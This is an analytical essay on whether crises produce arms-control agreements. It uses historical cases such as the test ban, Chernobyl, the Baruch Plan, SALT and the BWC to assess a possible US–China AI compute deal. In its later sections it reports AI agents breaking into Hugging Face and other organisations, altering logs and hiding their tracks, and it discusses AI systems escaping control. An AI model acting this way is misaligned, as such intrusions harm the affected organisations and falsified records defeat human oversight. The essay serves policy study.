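In Zartman's account, the parties' readiness to negotiate depends on whether they think they are in a stalemate. A recent catastrophe or near-catastrophe can help by showing them how much worse things could get, but they can feel trapped without one. An arms race can be expensive and dangerous without being a stalemate if either side expects to win it. An AI accident might therefore be a catastrophe without convincing the United States and China that they are in a stalemate.

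Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, describes a slower kind of learning. He examines five parts of the nuclear relationship, including the weapons' destructive power, the problem of controlling them and the danger of their spread, and finds that the two governments had learned more in some than in others. What they learned affected the rules they agreed on, and the rules affected what they learned next. A crisis is therefore only one way for governments to learn, and officials who run a modest agreement for ten years may learn as much with less risk.

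### From Cuba to the partial test ban

In March 1958 the Soviet Union said it would stop testing nuclear weapons and called on the United States and Britain to stop too. Fallout had become a worldwide worry, especially after an American test in the Pacific in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, Burr and Montford (2003) use declassified American documents to trace the talks that followed.

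Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect tests in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year. All three countries held a last round of tests, and talks on a permanent ban opened on 31 October.

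Underground tests caused most of the trouble, because a small one looks like an earthquake on a seismograph. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet negotiators wanted a veto over the visits, and after they gave that up, the two sides argued over the number of visits. In January 1959 the Americans announced new data suggesting that the Geneva scientists had been too optimistic. The data were wrong, because the US Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. The Soviet side was right to challenge the figures, but the work was so secret that the mistake took years to find.

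By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had nevertheless agreed on the outline of a treaty that would ban all tests except small underground ones, which the parties would suspend for a time. The leaders had only to settle the length of that suspension and the number of inspections at a Paris summit in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory. According to an account published by the Hoover Institution, this ended any remaining chance of an agreement under Eisenhower. The next year, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the two countries exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Two crises therefore set the negotiation back before a third helped it.

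The treaty that they eventually signed had been available throughout this period. Eisenhower had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone in April 1959, and the United States suggested similar bans in 1961 and 1962. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* lists another offer, in February 1960, which the Soviet Union also refused. Buchleiter's *Crises as Catalysts* gives much of the credit for preserving the idea to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which the Kennedy administration helped create in September 1961. While the talks were deadlocked, the agency's staff worked out a limited ban that needed no inspectors.

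In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy thought the chance of war was "between 1 in 3 and even", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *ABLE ARCHER at 35* (2018).

The hotline was the first agreement to follow the crisis. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, which reproduces a State Department history, shows that the United States and the Soviet Union had both suggested better communication between leaders earlier in 1962, but only as small parts of much larger plans for general disarmament. In December the United States proposed it as a separate measure, and the two sides signed on 20 June 1963. The crisis had turned a minor part of a stalled package into an agreement of its own. The line proved useful in the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, when the United States used it to explain what its fleet was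 doing in the Mediterranean.

The test ban was harder to agree on. After the crisis the two sides tried again for a comprehensive treaty, but even though they had just come close to nuclear war, they could not agree on the number of inspections. Khrushchev offered two or three a year. The Americans had been asking for eight to ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, which left a gap of perhaps two. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". This is the fear that Coe and Vaynman describe, and it seems to have been stronger than the fear of another crisis like Cuba.

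Kennedy broke the deadlock with a speech in June 1963, in which he called for an easing of the Cold War and announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Secret messages between the leaders had prepared the way. Khrushchev dropped his objection to a limited ban, and on 5 August the three governments signed a treaty prohibiting tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Senate approved it 80 to 19.

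It is fair to credit the crisis with bringing about the agreement, but the agreement covered less than the one the negotiators had spent four years on. Underground testing became routine and the arms race went on. A treaty banning all tests was not adopted until 1996 and has never come into force.

Both leaders also had other motives. Kennedy hoped that a ban would put pressure on China, which was about to build a bomb. Khrushchev worried about West Germany getting one, and he could use the treaty to isolate Mao, with whom he was quarrelling. The crisis also let Kennedy act on a belief in arms control that, as Bidgood (2025) points out in *Five Questions on What History Can Teach Us About Today’s Nuclear World*, he had held long before Cuba.

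### Chernobyl

The accident at Chernobyl led to agreements even faster. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government made no public announcement for two days, and by then workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. In May the International Atomic Energy Agency called in experts from its member states to draft two conventions. The experts finished the drafts in four weeks that summer, and the members adopted both conventions on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

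One convention obliges a country to tell others promptly about an accident that could send dangerous radiation across a border, and the other covers emergency help. Almost exactly as Kingdon's model predicts, the drafters could work quickly because the agency had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects, in 1984 and 1985, to little attention.

The Soviet Union also behaved very differently after Chernobyl than China did in 2020. In August 1986 its scientists gave a surprisingly frank account of the accident to a meeting in Vienna, though they put too much blame on the operators and too little on the reactor's design. Mikhail Gorbachev had been in power for a year and wanted to show that he was a new kind of leader. Nye notes that Gorbachev called that summer for "an international regime for the safe development of nuclear energy". A government at fault may become more open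 if its leader sees an advantage in it.

But neither convention limited reactors or gave anyone the right to inspect them. The duty to notify does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, which the nuclear powers said they would report voluntarily. Governments did not finish a convention on reactor safety until 1994, and it relies on countries reading and discussing one another's reports. So the worst accident in the history of nuclear power led to the equivalent of level 2 within months, and to something like level 3 after eight years.

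### Why the atomic bomb did not lead to shared control

The Baruch Plan of 1946 is the closest governments have come to putting a strategic technology under joint control. It grew out of a report by an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. The authority would spread the plants among several countries so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would still have plants of their own and perhaps a year's warning. Plan A places data centres in Mongolia and Canada for a similar reason.

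Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs last, once the authority was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the controls worked out afterwards. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union, which could veto it in the Security Council, abstained, and the plan went no further.

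A detailed plan was ready less than a year after the shock of Hiroshima, but the American and Soviet governments had drawn different lessons from the bombing. Stalin saw from Hiroshima what the Americans could do to him, and he feared being without the bomb much more than he feared the bomb itself. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, he signed the decree that turned the Soviet atomic project into a crash programme.

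The order of the steps made things worse, because the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own project and open its mines to foreigners while the United States still held the only bombs. Even after handing them over, the Americans would have known how to make more. Stalin had no reason to trust the stronger side to carry out its part later. The Americans weren't in a hurry either, since many expected their monopoly to last a decade or longer, though the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

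The situation in 1946 was not quite a crisis by the definition used here, since neither leader had to decide anything within weeks. A more urgent danger might have moved them, but only if both had feared it in the same way, as with fallout or a reactor accident. They did not fear the bomb in the same way, because only one side had it.

### Agreements without an acute crisis

The first major arms limitation treaty of the twentieth century was negotiated to save money. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that their taxpayers didn't want to pay for. In November 1921, the American secretary of state opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap specific American ships and naming the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped too. Twelve weeks later, five countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which fixed the battleship tonnage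 of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy.

The negotiators could settle so quickly partly because battleships were easy to count. American codebreakers were also reading Japan's telegrams, an advantage no diplomat can rely on, and knew that Tokyo would accept 60% of the American tonnage if pressed, although its delegates were demanding 70%. This solved Fearon's problem of private information, at least for the Americans. In return for accepting 60%, Japan received a promise that the Americans and British would build no new fortifications in much of the western Pacific.

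The treaty held for over a decade, but it did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed by building them until another treaty capped the number in 1930. Japan came to see its ratio as an insult and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that the treaty had by then shaped the other navies around limits that Japan no longer accepted, and so favoured the country that left. This argument has some merit, but Japan's rivals had warning, because Japan had to give two years' notice and they could see the shipyards.

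Parity helped bring about the 1972 agreements. The United States had far more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis. By the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union had caught up, and neither side could expect to gain a useful lead at a bearable price. In Zartman's terms, they had reached a stalemate. Both could also count missile silos by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors.

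A crisis delayed the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The United States and the Soviet Union were about to announce them in August 1968 when Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia, and the Americans put them off for more than a year. The talks produced two agreements in May 1972. SALT I froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, later reduced to one.

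SALT I had the same weakness as the naval treaty. It limited launchers, not warheads, so each side put several warheads on each missile, and the number of warheads rose steeply. The ABM Treaty did better. It was meant to keep both countries open to attack, since a country that could defend itself might be tempted to strike first. The Soviet Union broke it by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. American satellites spotted the radar in 1983, and after years of denial Moscow admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. In 2002 the United States left the treaty to build missile defences.

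The other early agreements covered things no country wanted much. Twelve countries, including both superpowers, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, after about 60 preparatory meetings. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent and sets aside territorial disputes. It also lets the leading members inspect any station at any time. The Soviet Union was refusing inspectors on its own territory in the test ban talks that same year, but it had nothing to hide in Antarctica. The treaty is still in force, and American inspectors visited a Chinese site under it in 2020.

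The ban on blinding lasers is similar. Sweden and the Red Cross campaigned for it for about a decade, and governments adopted it in October 1995, before any army had used such weapons on a large scale. It forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently. Laser technology is widespread, and governments gave up only this one use of it. Armies lost little because they kept their laser rangefinders and the lasers that guide bombs. No inspectors check compliance, but there has been no sign of wide use since.

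Richard Nixon renounced germ weapons in 1969 because they, too, seemed unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons altogether but has no provision for inspection. The United States had already given up its own germ weapons, so it saw little to lose by signing.

The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of them in institutes that appeared to do ordinary medical research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. R Street treats this as the worse of its two warnings, because the countries that complied did not see what was happening. Some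 Soviet scientists assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme and shown Moscow that there was no American programme to match.

### What studies of the record find

Bidgood (2024), in *Do Nuclear Crises Lead to Arms Control?*, tests the belief that a nuclear scare convinces leaders of the need for restraint, and finds that the evidence does not support it. Arms control followed only some crises, usually those in which the leader had already favoured it. A president who thinks that strength prevents war could respond to the same crisis by ordering a build-up. She concludes that voters would do better to elect leaders who already value arms control than to wait for a crisis to change leaders' minds.

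Buchleiter is more hopeful. He thinks that coming close to war pushed both Kennedy and Khrushchev to restart talks, and that preparation allows governments to use such moments. Both historians describe the crisis as creating an opportunity for agreement, but they disagree about whether it also changed anyone's mind. Bidgood has the better evidence on Kennedy, whose views are well documented. Khrushchev's case is less certain, since he accepted a treaty in 1963 that he had been refusing since 1959.

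In *Working with the Adversary*, McDonnell (2023) compares three attempts at nuclear cooperation. In July 1955 Eisenhower proposed that the superpowers let each other's planes photograph their territory, and Moscow rejected the idea within two weeks. The second attempt, a moratorium on nuclear tests, lasted nearly three years before it collapsed. In the third, which succeeded, the two governments privately agreed between 1964 and 1966 on what NATO could do with American nuclear weapons in Europe. This agreement kept West Germany from having its own nuclear weapons and opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. McDonnell concludes that cooperation is more likely to start and to last when neither side worries about the other gaining more, when leaders think in decades, and when cheating is hard to hide, and he does not include a crisis among these conditions.

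*Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* covers more cases in a narrower field. It examines 22 agreements on non-nuclear forces to find combinations of conditions that lead to success or failure. One combination that led to failure was great-power rivalry with numerical limits on national forces. Rivalry may also lead to failure when the parties don't hand any of the work to an international organisation. Both findings are discouraging for a chip quota that two rivals run between themselves, though military forces in Europe are very different from data centres.

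These studies can only cover crises that people survived and know about. Suppose there were ten equally dangerous crises, of which two led to nuclear war, five to a build-up or little change, and three to a treaty. Few historians would survive the wars to record them, and even if luck had prevented the wars, histories of arms control would still focus on the three treaties. Readers would think that danger leads to agreement, although it did so in only three of the ten crises.

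Governments also hide nuclear close calls, and a chapter from Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory that works for the US military, notes that they have very strong incentives to do so. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, and the public heard about it only after the Cold War. A close call that nobody knows about can't open a policy window. Kalanyos, in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, argues that luck was essential in such cases and also shaped how both governments made decisions afterwards.

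Even the famous cases are ambiguous. Buchleiter notes that, according to documents released since, Warsaw Pact leaders did not seriously expect a NATO exercise in November 1983 to hide a strike, although some people credit the exercise, and the fear it supposedly caused in Moscow, with turning Ronald Reagan towards the missile treaty of 1987. The Cuban missile crisis led to a Soviet build-up as well as to a treaty in 1963. Soviet leaders had backed down because they were weaker, resolved not to do so again, and spent the 1960s adding missiles. This created the parity that made SALT I possible in 1972, so the crisis may have contributed more to arms control through the arms race that followed than through the fear that led to the 1963 treaty.

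### How long agreements last

Plan A's agreement would need to last about ten years. Astral Codex Ten treats the agreement's collapse as the biggest risk of going too slowly and cites two precedents, the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons and the Iran nuclear deal. The table adds other agreements that limited what a country could have or do.

| Agreement | In force | Years | How it ended |
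|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | 13 | Japan withdrew |
| Nuclear test moratorium | 1958–1961 | almost 3 | Soviet Union resumed tests |
| SALT I | 1972–1977 | 5 | Expired as planned |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | almost 30 | United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty | 1988–2019 | 31 | United States withdrew, citing Russian cheating |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 15 | Expired as planned |
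| New START | 2011–2026 | 15 | Expired, three years after Russia suspended it |
| Iran deal | 2016–2018 | just over 2 | United States withdrew; Iran later exceeded the limits |

Five of the eight agreements lasted more than ten years, and SALT I was never meant to last that long. This record looks better for Plan A than pessimism about arms control would suggest. However, the table leaves out treaties that leaders signed but legislatures never approved, such as SALT II. The parties to the long-lived agreements were also fairly evenly matched for most of that time.

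New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections ran for nine years until the pandemic halted them in March 2020, and they never resumed. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023 over the war in Ukraine, and it expired three years later. CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, attributes the end of the "golden age" of arms control partly to the long decline in relations between the United States and Russia. A compute agreement would be similarly vulnerable to a dispute over Taiwan.

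The Iran deal failed for a different reason, even though its verification worked. International inspectors kept reporting that Iran was within its limits, but the United States left because a new president thought the terms were bad. Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the limits. New Frontiers' *Nuclear Threats* mentions that the two countries were at war by February 2026.

Agreements that don't cap the size of a country's forces have lasted much longer, since a country has less to gain by leaving them. The Antarctic Treaty, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the nuclear accident conventions adopted after Chernobyl and the ban on blinding laser weapons are all still in force.

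### Which cases resemble compute

The best comparison for counting chips is with battleships and missile silos. R Street objects that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, since the number of parameters in a model (the internal values that training adjusts) is a poor guide to what it can do. That is a good argument against limiting parameters, but chips are much more like tonnage. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concentrates on AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips because checking it seems relatively feasible. The record also suggests that AI companies with a fixed number of chips would put their effort into better algorithms, much as navies under earlier limits turned to cruisers and missile forces to extra warheads.

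It is as hard to tell from outside what chips are being used for as it is to tell whether a laboratory is making vaccines or anthrax. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how badly a ban on a particular use can fail when inspectors are not allowed inside.

The balance of power is a greater obstacle. The United States and the Soviet Union were about level when they signed SALT I, and in the 1922 naval treaty Japan accepted three fifths of the American tonnage. If the United States has ten times as much compute as China, the comparison is with 1946, when the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union was racing to get it. The match isn't exact, because China has good models and its own chip industry, while Stalin had no bomb. But the United States and China could have nearly the same argument over whether China opens its data centres before or after it receives more chips as the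 two sides had in 1946 over who would disarm first.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) adds that agreements are harder to maintain when more actors can obtain the technology, and Scher and colleagues expect that to happen with chips. Compute does poorly on what may be the most important of McDonnell's conditions, because both governments care intensely about who gains more.

The ABM Treaty is the only successful agreement that resembles a switch. Two rivals agreed to leave themselves vulnerable and kept to it for almost 30 years, which shows that the idea behind MACD isn't absurd. Unlike the parties to MACD, though, they were already vulnerable when they signed. Neither could have built a defence that worked, so they gave up only the hope of building one.

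The 1963 test ban may be the most useful comparison. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which they could detect from far away, but still allowed underground tests, because small ones could not be detected that way. The equivalent for compute would be a cap on very large new data centres, which each side could check by satellite. This would be a limited version of level 4.

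## What an AI crisis would change in the negotiation

A crisis could push the United States and China towards a deal, or it could make them race harder or try to sabotage each other. A deal would be most likely if both governments felt threatened in the same way, could agree on what had happened, and still had time to act. The table compares four possible crises on those points.

| Crisis | Would both feel threatened alike? | Could they agree on what happened? | Would time remain? | Likeliest push |
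|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system escapes control | Yes, if it reaches both countries | Only with the developer's records | Yes, if the system is fairly weak | A deal |
| A large attack using AI | Yes, if criminals or terrorists did it | Slowly | Yes | Warnings and testing, or tighter controls |
| One side is near a breakout | No | Unlikely, because the evidence would be secret | Weeks or months | Racing or sabotage |
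| A military clash over chips or Taiwan | Yes, but by war and not by AI | On the facts, but not on who was to blame | Probably | Racing, then perhaps a deal once it is over |

### An AI system that escapes control

An escaped AI system is the crisis most likely to bring the two governments together, because it could threaten both without being under either's control. Kokotajlo compares the cooperation he hopes for to the American and Soviet alliance in the Second World War. The two countries had been close to enemies, and the Soviet Union kept spying on the American atomic bomb project, but their staffs still talked constantly about who would fight where and who would supply what. He imagines hundreds of officials in Washington and Beijing working together in the same way.

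The wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union broke down soon after Germany's defeat, and by 1946 the two countries couldn't agree on how to control atomic weapons. A deal made to contain an escaped AI system might similarly lose support once engineers had shut the system down.

An accident that alarmed only Washington could be enough for an agreement, because in the worked example China would accept the better deal even without fearing a catastrophe. But Beijing would see that Washington had become more eager to sign, and might ask for more chips or fewer inspectors.

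Establishing the facts could take longer than leaders would be willing to wait. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a research group that investigated independently, published its account of the agents' reasoning on 26 August. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

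OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, and neither had reason to think the other was starting a war. If Chinese investigators found the same agents in a Chinese network, they would have to rely on records from the country they suspected. The agents at Hugging Face had also altered their logs, so the American government might hand over false records without knowing it.

If an AI system escaped, the time left to negotiate would depend on how capable it was. The two governments could contain a weak system and then spend months negotiating. But if the system could copy itself faster than people could find the copies, an agreement about future training runs would do nothing about the immediate danger.

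### A large attack that uses AI

Criminals who used AI to shut down banks or hospitals could threaten both countries, wherever the model came from. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment make this point about models built in San Francisco and Shenzhen, and they expect Chinese models to match the best American ones at hacking soon.

A cyberattack carried out with AI would give both governments a good reason to exchange warnings and compare safety tests, but a weaker reason to cap compute. Attackers could use a stolen or freely available model, which needs far fewer chips to run than to train. Defenders would want more chips so that their own models could find and repair weak software first. Even a threat that both governments took equally seriously might therefore lead them to build more data centres.

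If the attackers had used a Chinese model, many Americans would blame China whether or not its government was involved. Bessent already argues that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times. Chinese officials, by contrast, worry about that lead. Anthropic left China out when it gave selected companies early access to Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws. The research firm IDC China warned that such exclusion could leave China a generation behind in AI defence, Laurie Chen of Reuters reports.

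Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, suggests a "no-blame" hotline for suspected AI incidents, so that a government could ask for help without accusing the other or admitting fault. This might keep talks calm on the first day of a crisis, but only if the other side answers. Chen notes that American officials have complained that China often doesn't pick up the existing military hotline.

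### Evidence that one side is near a breakout

Suppose both governments learned that an American project was close to superintelligence, and this raised the American chance of winning in the worked example from 0.7 to 0.95. Racing would then be worth 95 − 195q to the United States, where q is the probability that racing ends in catastrophe. The United States would accept the better deal only if it put q above 26%, compared with 15% before the news. It would accept the weaker deal only if it put q above 36%.

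Racing would now be worth at most 5 to China, so China would want a deal more than before, while the United States would want one less. If Washington refused, Beijing could prefer even a risky attempt at sabotage to waiting. If China were close to winning instead, the roles would be reversed.

The leading country might still stop if it feared its own project. Kokotajlo thinks this risk is an important difference between AI and nuclear weapons, which were very unlikely to turn on the country that owned them. A president who believed an American superintelligence would probably escape American control would have a reason to stop no matter how far behind China was. But the people running the project would presumably tell him they could control it.

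The governments would also have trouble agreeing that a breakout was under way. Spies would supply much of the evidence, and showing it to the other side could expose them. There is also no obvious threshold that marks a breakout. *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that American companies are already beginning to use their best models to train the next generation. An analyst might see only a gradual increase in the work AI systems do, and a nervous government might mistake an ordinary training run for a breakout.

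*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a world in which countries restrain each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. It argues that this is stable only if each country can see the other's projects clearly and could damage them. It suggests that promises not to attack and ways to share AI's benefits might help turn such a stand-off into a verified agreement. Those would be much easier to negotiate before either side believed it had only weeks left to act.

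### A clash over chips or Taiwan

At the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Xi warned Trump that mishandling Taiwan could lead to conflict. A war scare over Taiwan would threaten both countries and the supply of advanced processors from TSMC. A blockade could halt production of new chips for American companies while Chinese factories continued to make weaker ones. Washington would then value its existing chips even more and be less likely to give Chinese inspectors access to them.

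The Cuban missile crisis led to a hotline eight months later, so a compute deal could follow a clash over Taiwan. But the leaders would have learned about the danger of war and might not change their minds about AI. The most likely result would be better communication between the two militaries.

A dispute over chips could also become serious without any fighting. After Washington tightened its restrictions in November 2026, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said that the aftermath of Jensen Huang's downfall at Nvidia could still cause a major escalation, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The 2025 trade truce suggests that if the dispute had worsened, the two leaders might have settled it by restoring sales of minerals and chips. That would have given China more compute without either country accepting a limit.

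### The warnings of 2026

None of the AI events of 2026 was a crisis as defined here, but several of them alarmed officials. Those events occurred between the main steps in the talks.

| Date in 2026 | AI event | Government action |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | | White House proposes to leave AI companies largely free |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos | |
| 10 April | | US officials meet finance leaders about Mythos |
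| Mid-May | | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to hold AI talks |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses intrusions by its models | |
| 16 September | OpenAI discloses six more cases of agents misbehaving | |
| 20 September | | Bessent proposes an incident alert system |
| 24–25 September | | Trump and Xi agree on the incident channel |

Mythos changed American policy quickly. Less than three weeks after the White House proposed to leave companies largely free, Anthropic announced that the model was too dangerous to release widely. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026) reports that Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, hastily gathered finance leaders three days later. *Anthropic’s Mythos throws White House AI strategy into ‘chaos’* (Gokmen, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report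 that Vice President Vance was alarmed and told the heads of the AI companies that everyone needed to work together. By May the White House was considering formal oversight of the most advanced models.

Chinese officials shared American officials' fear of what would happen if Mythos reached criminals or terrorists, but they also faced a powerful American model that they couldn't use. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes this private worry, which China didn't express in its public support for open AI. Such an unequal threat helped prevent an agreement on the atomic bomb in 1946, but it didn't prevent talks in 2026, since neither government had to give anything up to hold them.

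### What officials say caused the talks

American officials told reporters before the May summit that shared alarm about the Mythos model had prompted quiet discussions about reviving an emergency channel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). White House officials also told Reuters that systems like Mythos had made a channel with China essential. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, said the Trump administration had shown little interest in the dialogue until "the past few weeks".

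The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports another explanation from Bessent, who said China was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead. Both explanations could be true, since Mythos was both a danger and a sign of the American lead. But if China came to talk because it was frightened, another accident might make it willing to go further in negotiations, whereas if it came because it was behind, it might lose interest as it caught up.

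The order of events can't settle this. Trump had said in October 2025 that he would visit China the following spring, so the two leaders were going to meet, and might have discussed AI, whether or not Anthropic announced a new model. An administration that had opposed regulation also had a reason to blame an outside event for its change of mind. Still, officials said at the time that Mythos had influenced them, which is better evidence than dates alone.

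There is less evidence that the July break-in produced the September channel. American officials were already looking for a channel in May, and the two governments had considered something like a "red phone" for AI as early as 2023, so the break-in can't have given them the idea, though it may have made them more willing to complete the channel. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the Los Angeles Times that China was watching the Hugging Face incident and others like it very closely.

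The slow pace of the talks, though, suggests that the break-in did not create great urgency. Two months passed before Bessent made his proposal. A week before the September summit, Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that the two sides were supposed to have held at least one meeting by then and were stuck on the agenda. The Americans wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, and had suggested that companies in both countries "police themselves" and share information, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). Those proposals would make equal sense as a response to the break-in or to Mythos.

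More incidents came to light while the governments were preparing. An OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government health data portal, and on 16 September OpenAI disclosed cases, including some in which agents had hidden their tracks. Bessent presented the alert system four days later, but he could hardly have developed the idea in that time. When he explained the dialogue in November, he spoke of shared risks and misunderstandings without naming an incident.

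The warnings had no visible effect on compute limits. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington kept export controls out of its September proposal. Earlier that month, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, and China rejected the accusation. In November Washington tightened its chip controls. The model that made American officials want a hotline also gave them another reason to keep advanced chips away from China.

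Supporters of a deal can fairly reply that these events were mild and that a disaster with many deaths would have a larger effect. But more incidents don't automatically make a leader more afraid. In mid-September, two months after the break-in, Trump called the growing concern about AI's dangers a "hoax". Chinese officials, by contrast, seem to have become more worried. In Geneva in 2024, they dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic, people who attended told the Los Angeles Times. By September 2026, China's spy chief was warning in print that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control, and an American official said this reflected private thinking in Xi's government.

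Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, cautions against reading too much into the change. He accepts that the Party wouldn't want an uncontrollable AI undermining its rule, but calls it a "huge leap" to conclude that Beijing wants a negotiated solution while it is behind. Beijing could respond by tightening control over its own companies and trying to catch up.

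### What a hurried agreement could verify

Leaders who began negotiating in a crisis would not have the one to two years needed for the verification equipment, so they might start by shutting down the largest data centres. Satellites could probably confirm that those sites had stopped giving off heat.

A complete shutdown would be very hard to maintain. Most AI compute serves customers, so cutting the power would also stop the AI tools that banks, hospitals and software companies had come to depend on. Both leaders would face pressure to restart the data centres within days. They would then need to know whether a site was serving customers or training a forbidden model. Inspectors could move in at once, but they couldn't see what the chips were calculating without the missing equipment.

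Without that equipment, the two governments would have to rely on promises. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has already rejected promises from Beijing because "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). A crisis might make a president willing to accept a promise that can't be verified, but it wouldn't make the promise easier to check. The agreement could then fail over a rumour of a hidden cluster, even if neither side was cheating.

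The terms might also be poor. Leaders with three days to negotiate would probably take a limit from whatever draft was available, such as the low ceiling on training runs in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty. A president could adopt that ceiling without knowing which companies it would affect or whether they would sue. He might then weaken it as soon as the emergency ended.

A short, unverified halt could still be useful. The Soviet Union and the United States stopped nuclear tests for almost three years before any treaty required it, and a halt of even a few weeks might let engineers contain an escaped AI system. If the governments already had verification designs and trained inspectors, they could also begin to verify the halt, but if they first had to agree on what counts as a training run, it might end before they made much progress.

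### What war games can show

War games support the worry about timing, although they can't give the odds of a deal. In the games that Kokotajlo's team has run, the players usually unplugged their data centres too late or not at all. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games, over four years, of Intelligence Rising, in which players guide AI's development through an imagined future. International agreements recurred, but so did difficulties in making them robust, and unexpected crises could dramatically change a game's course.

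Players in such exercises know they are there to discuss dangerous AI, so they may recognise a warning sooner than a president would. They also don't have to persuade Congress or the Politburo, and they face no consequences for making a concession. But they have only hours to learn roles that real officials have held for years, so they might miss a compromise that a diplomat would see.

War games are more useful for finding gaps in a plan. If the players agree to a halt but can't say who would inspect the data centres, the organisers have found a real gap, even if the players behaved unrealistically. American and Chinese officials could also rehearse an incident, perhaps through the unofficial dialogues, to find out whether they could reach the right people.

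### Preparing before a crisis

The case for preparing rests on Milton Friedman's point that people who already have a plan have an advantage in a crisis. In a small example of this, leaders could adopt the incident channel within months of becoming alarmed because the idea was simple and officials had known about it since 2023. They had no comparably simple proposal for compute.

In the Plan A scenario, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, several "Mythos moments" convince Washington that AI is out of control, and the president proposes a deal to China. The scenario also assumes an unusually wise American government. The real Mythos moment led to a dialogue and a plan for a hotline, so the deal in the scenario may depend as much on that wise government as on the crises.

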